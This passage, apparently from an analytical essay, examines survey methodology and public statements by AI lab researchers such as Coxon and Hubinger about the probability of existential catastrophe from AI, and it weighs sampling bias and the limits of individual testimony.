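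With 25 participants, the study is too small to settle much more than that. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations, although the team asked for people who disagreed. The first author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. Participants gave views on one way AI could become dangerous, and the study doesn't report their estimates of the overall risk by employer.

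### Surveys that combine employers

Other recent surveys have asked for probabilities without separating lab staff. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Nine gave 70% or more. The organisers published no breakdown by employer.

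These figures look similar to those from the 2021 poll, but the question was different. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future in which people deliberately handed control to AI systems that shared many of their values. The 2021 questions were about a drastically worse future, so neither outcome would necessarily have counted.

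One critic also said the summit drew on a narrow circle. He complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, pointed them to essays by central figures in that circle, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the circle accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers agreed that the event attracted people with these views, but thought that many had answered the poll before reading the essays and that the results showed a wide range of opinion.

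A second critic listed five schools of thought outside this circle, including one at MIRI and one at Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of them were decently represented at the summit. The choice of guests could have raised or lowered the summit's average by several points, much as MIRI's five respondents raised the averages in 2021.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, included only nine participants from frontier AI companies, compared with 102 from universities, and it reports their ratings only in aggregate. If the nine had each rated a risk 30 percentage points higher than the rest did, the overall mean would have risen by one point.

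Researchers can recruit lab staff as a separate survey group. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees at AI companies with academic economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The study was about AI's effects on the American economy. Its growth forecasts can't substitute for estimates of existential risk, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy may expect either a good outcome or a disaster.

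### Coxon, Hubinger and the limits of testimony

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but felt they had to win the race because they thought no one else would act responsibly.

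If Coxon is right, labs differ enough that a survey that grouped them together would hide an important contrast. His description would also fit the earlier departures from OpenAI to Anthropic. But TechSpot (2026) reports that he was at OpenAI from July 2023 until July 2026, so he had worked at Anthropic for only about two months. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, so most of his daily colleagues were probably not safety researchers.

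Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had commented on drafts of the 2021 poll, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, although he considered the risk from current models low. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

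Hubinger's figure is high compared with those in the earlier surveys, as was a similar one from Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Hubinger's example shows that someone can lead safety research at a lab and still think disaster is quite likely.

Neither estimate shows how common such views are, because nobody knows how many colleagues would have given a different answer. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and 500 at one but only 50 at the other put the risk above 10%. If two worried people from each lab post about it, the public sees no difference between the labs. Surveys with low response rates have a similar weakness, but the number of people who didn't reply is known.

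Whether researchers speak out also depends on more than their opinions. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to write a post about it, and a worried one may keep quiet to protect a job or a friendship. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder and others as deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Coxon gave up his job, which is some evidence that he was sincere but also makes him unusual among the people he was describing.

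Counting the critics from each company would be a misleading way to rank how worried their staff are. Coxon's account implies that Anthropic's staff were more worried than OpenAI's, but according to Fortune, Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes before Coxon's, and most of the criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. More critics may leave a company because its staff are more worried, because it treats their concerns badly or because it has more employees.

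These statements are also compatible with very different probabilities. Hubinger gave a personal number, but he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree with that sentence, as could someone who puts it at 60%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment. The overall risk depends on how likely that condition is, and Christiano gave no figure for it in that statement. Even an explicit 10% may be less exact than it looks, since Axios notes that researchers at labs can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

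Coxon also thought that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones. If so, a survey that reached mostly team leaders would overstate concern across the company. An anonymous survey of all staff that recorded seniority and type of work could test his claims about both companies.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has set up an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns that employees might raise and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank the companies. This may encourage candid answers, but the results won't show whether staff at one company are more worried than staff at another.
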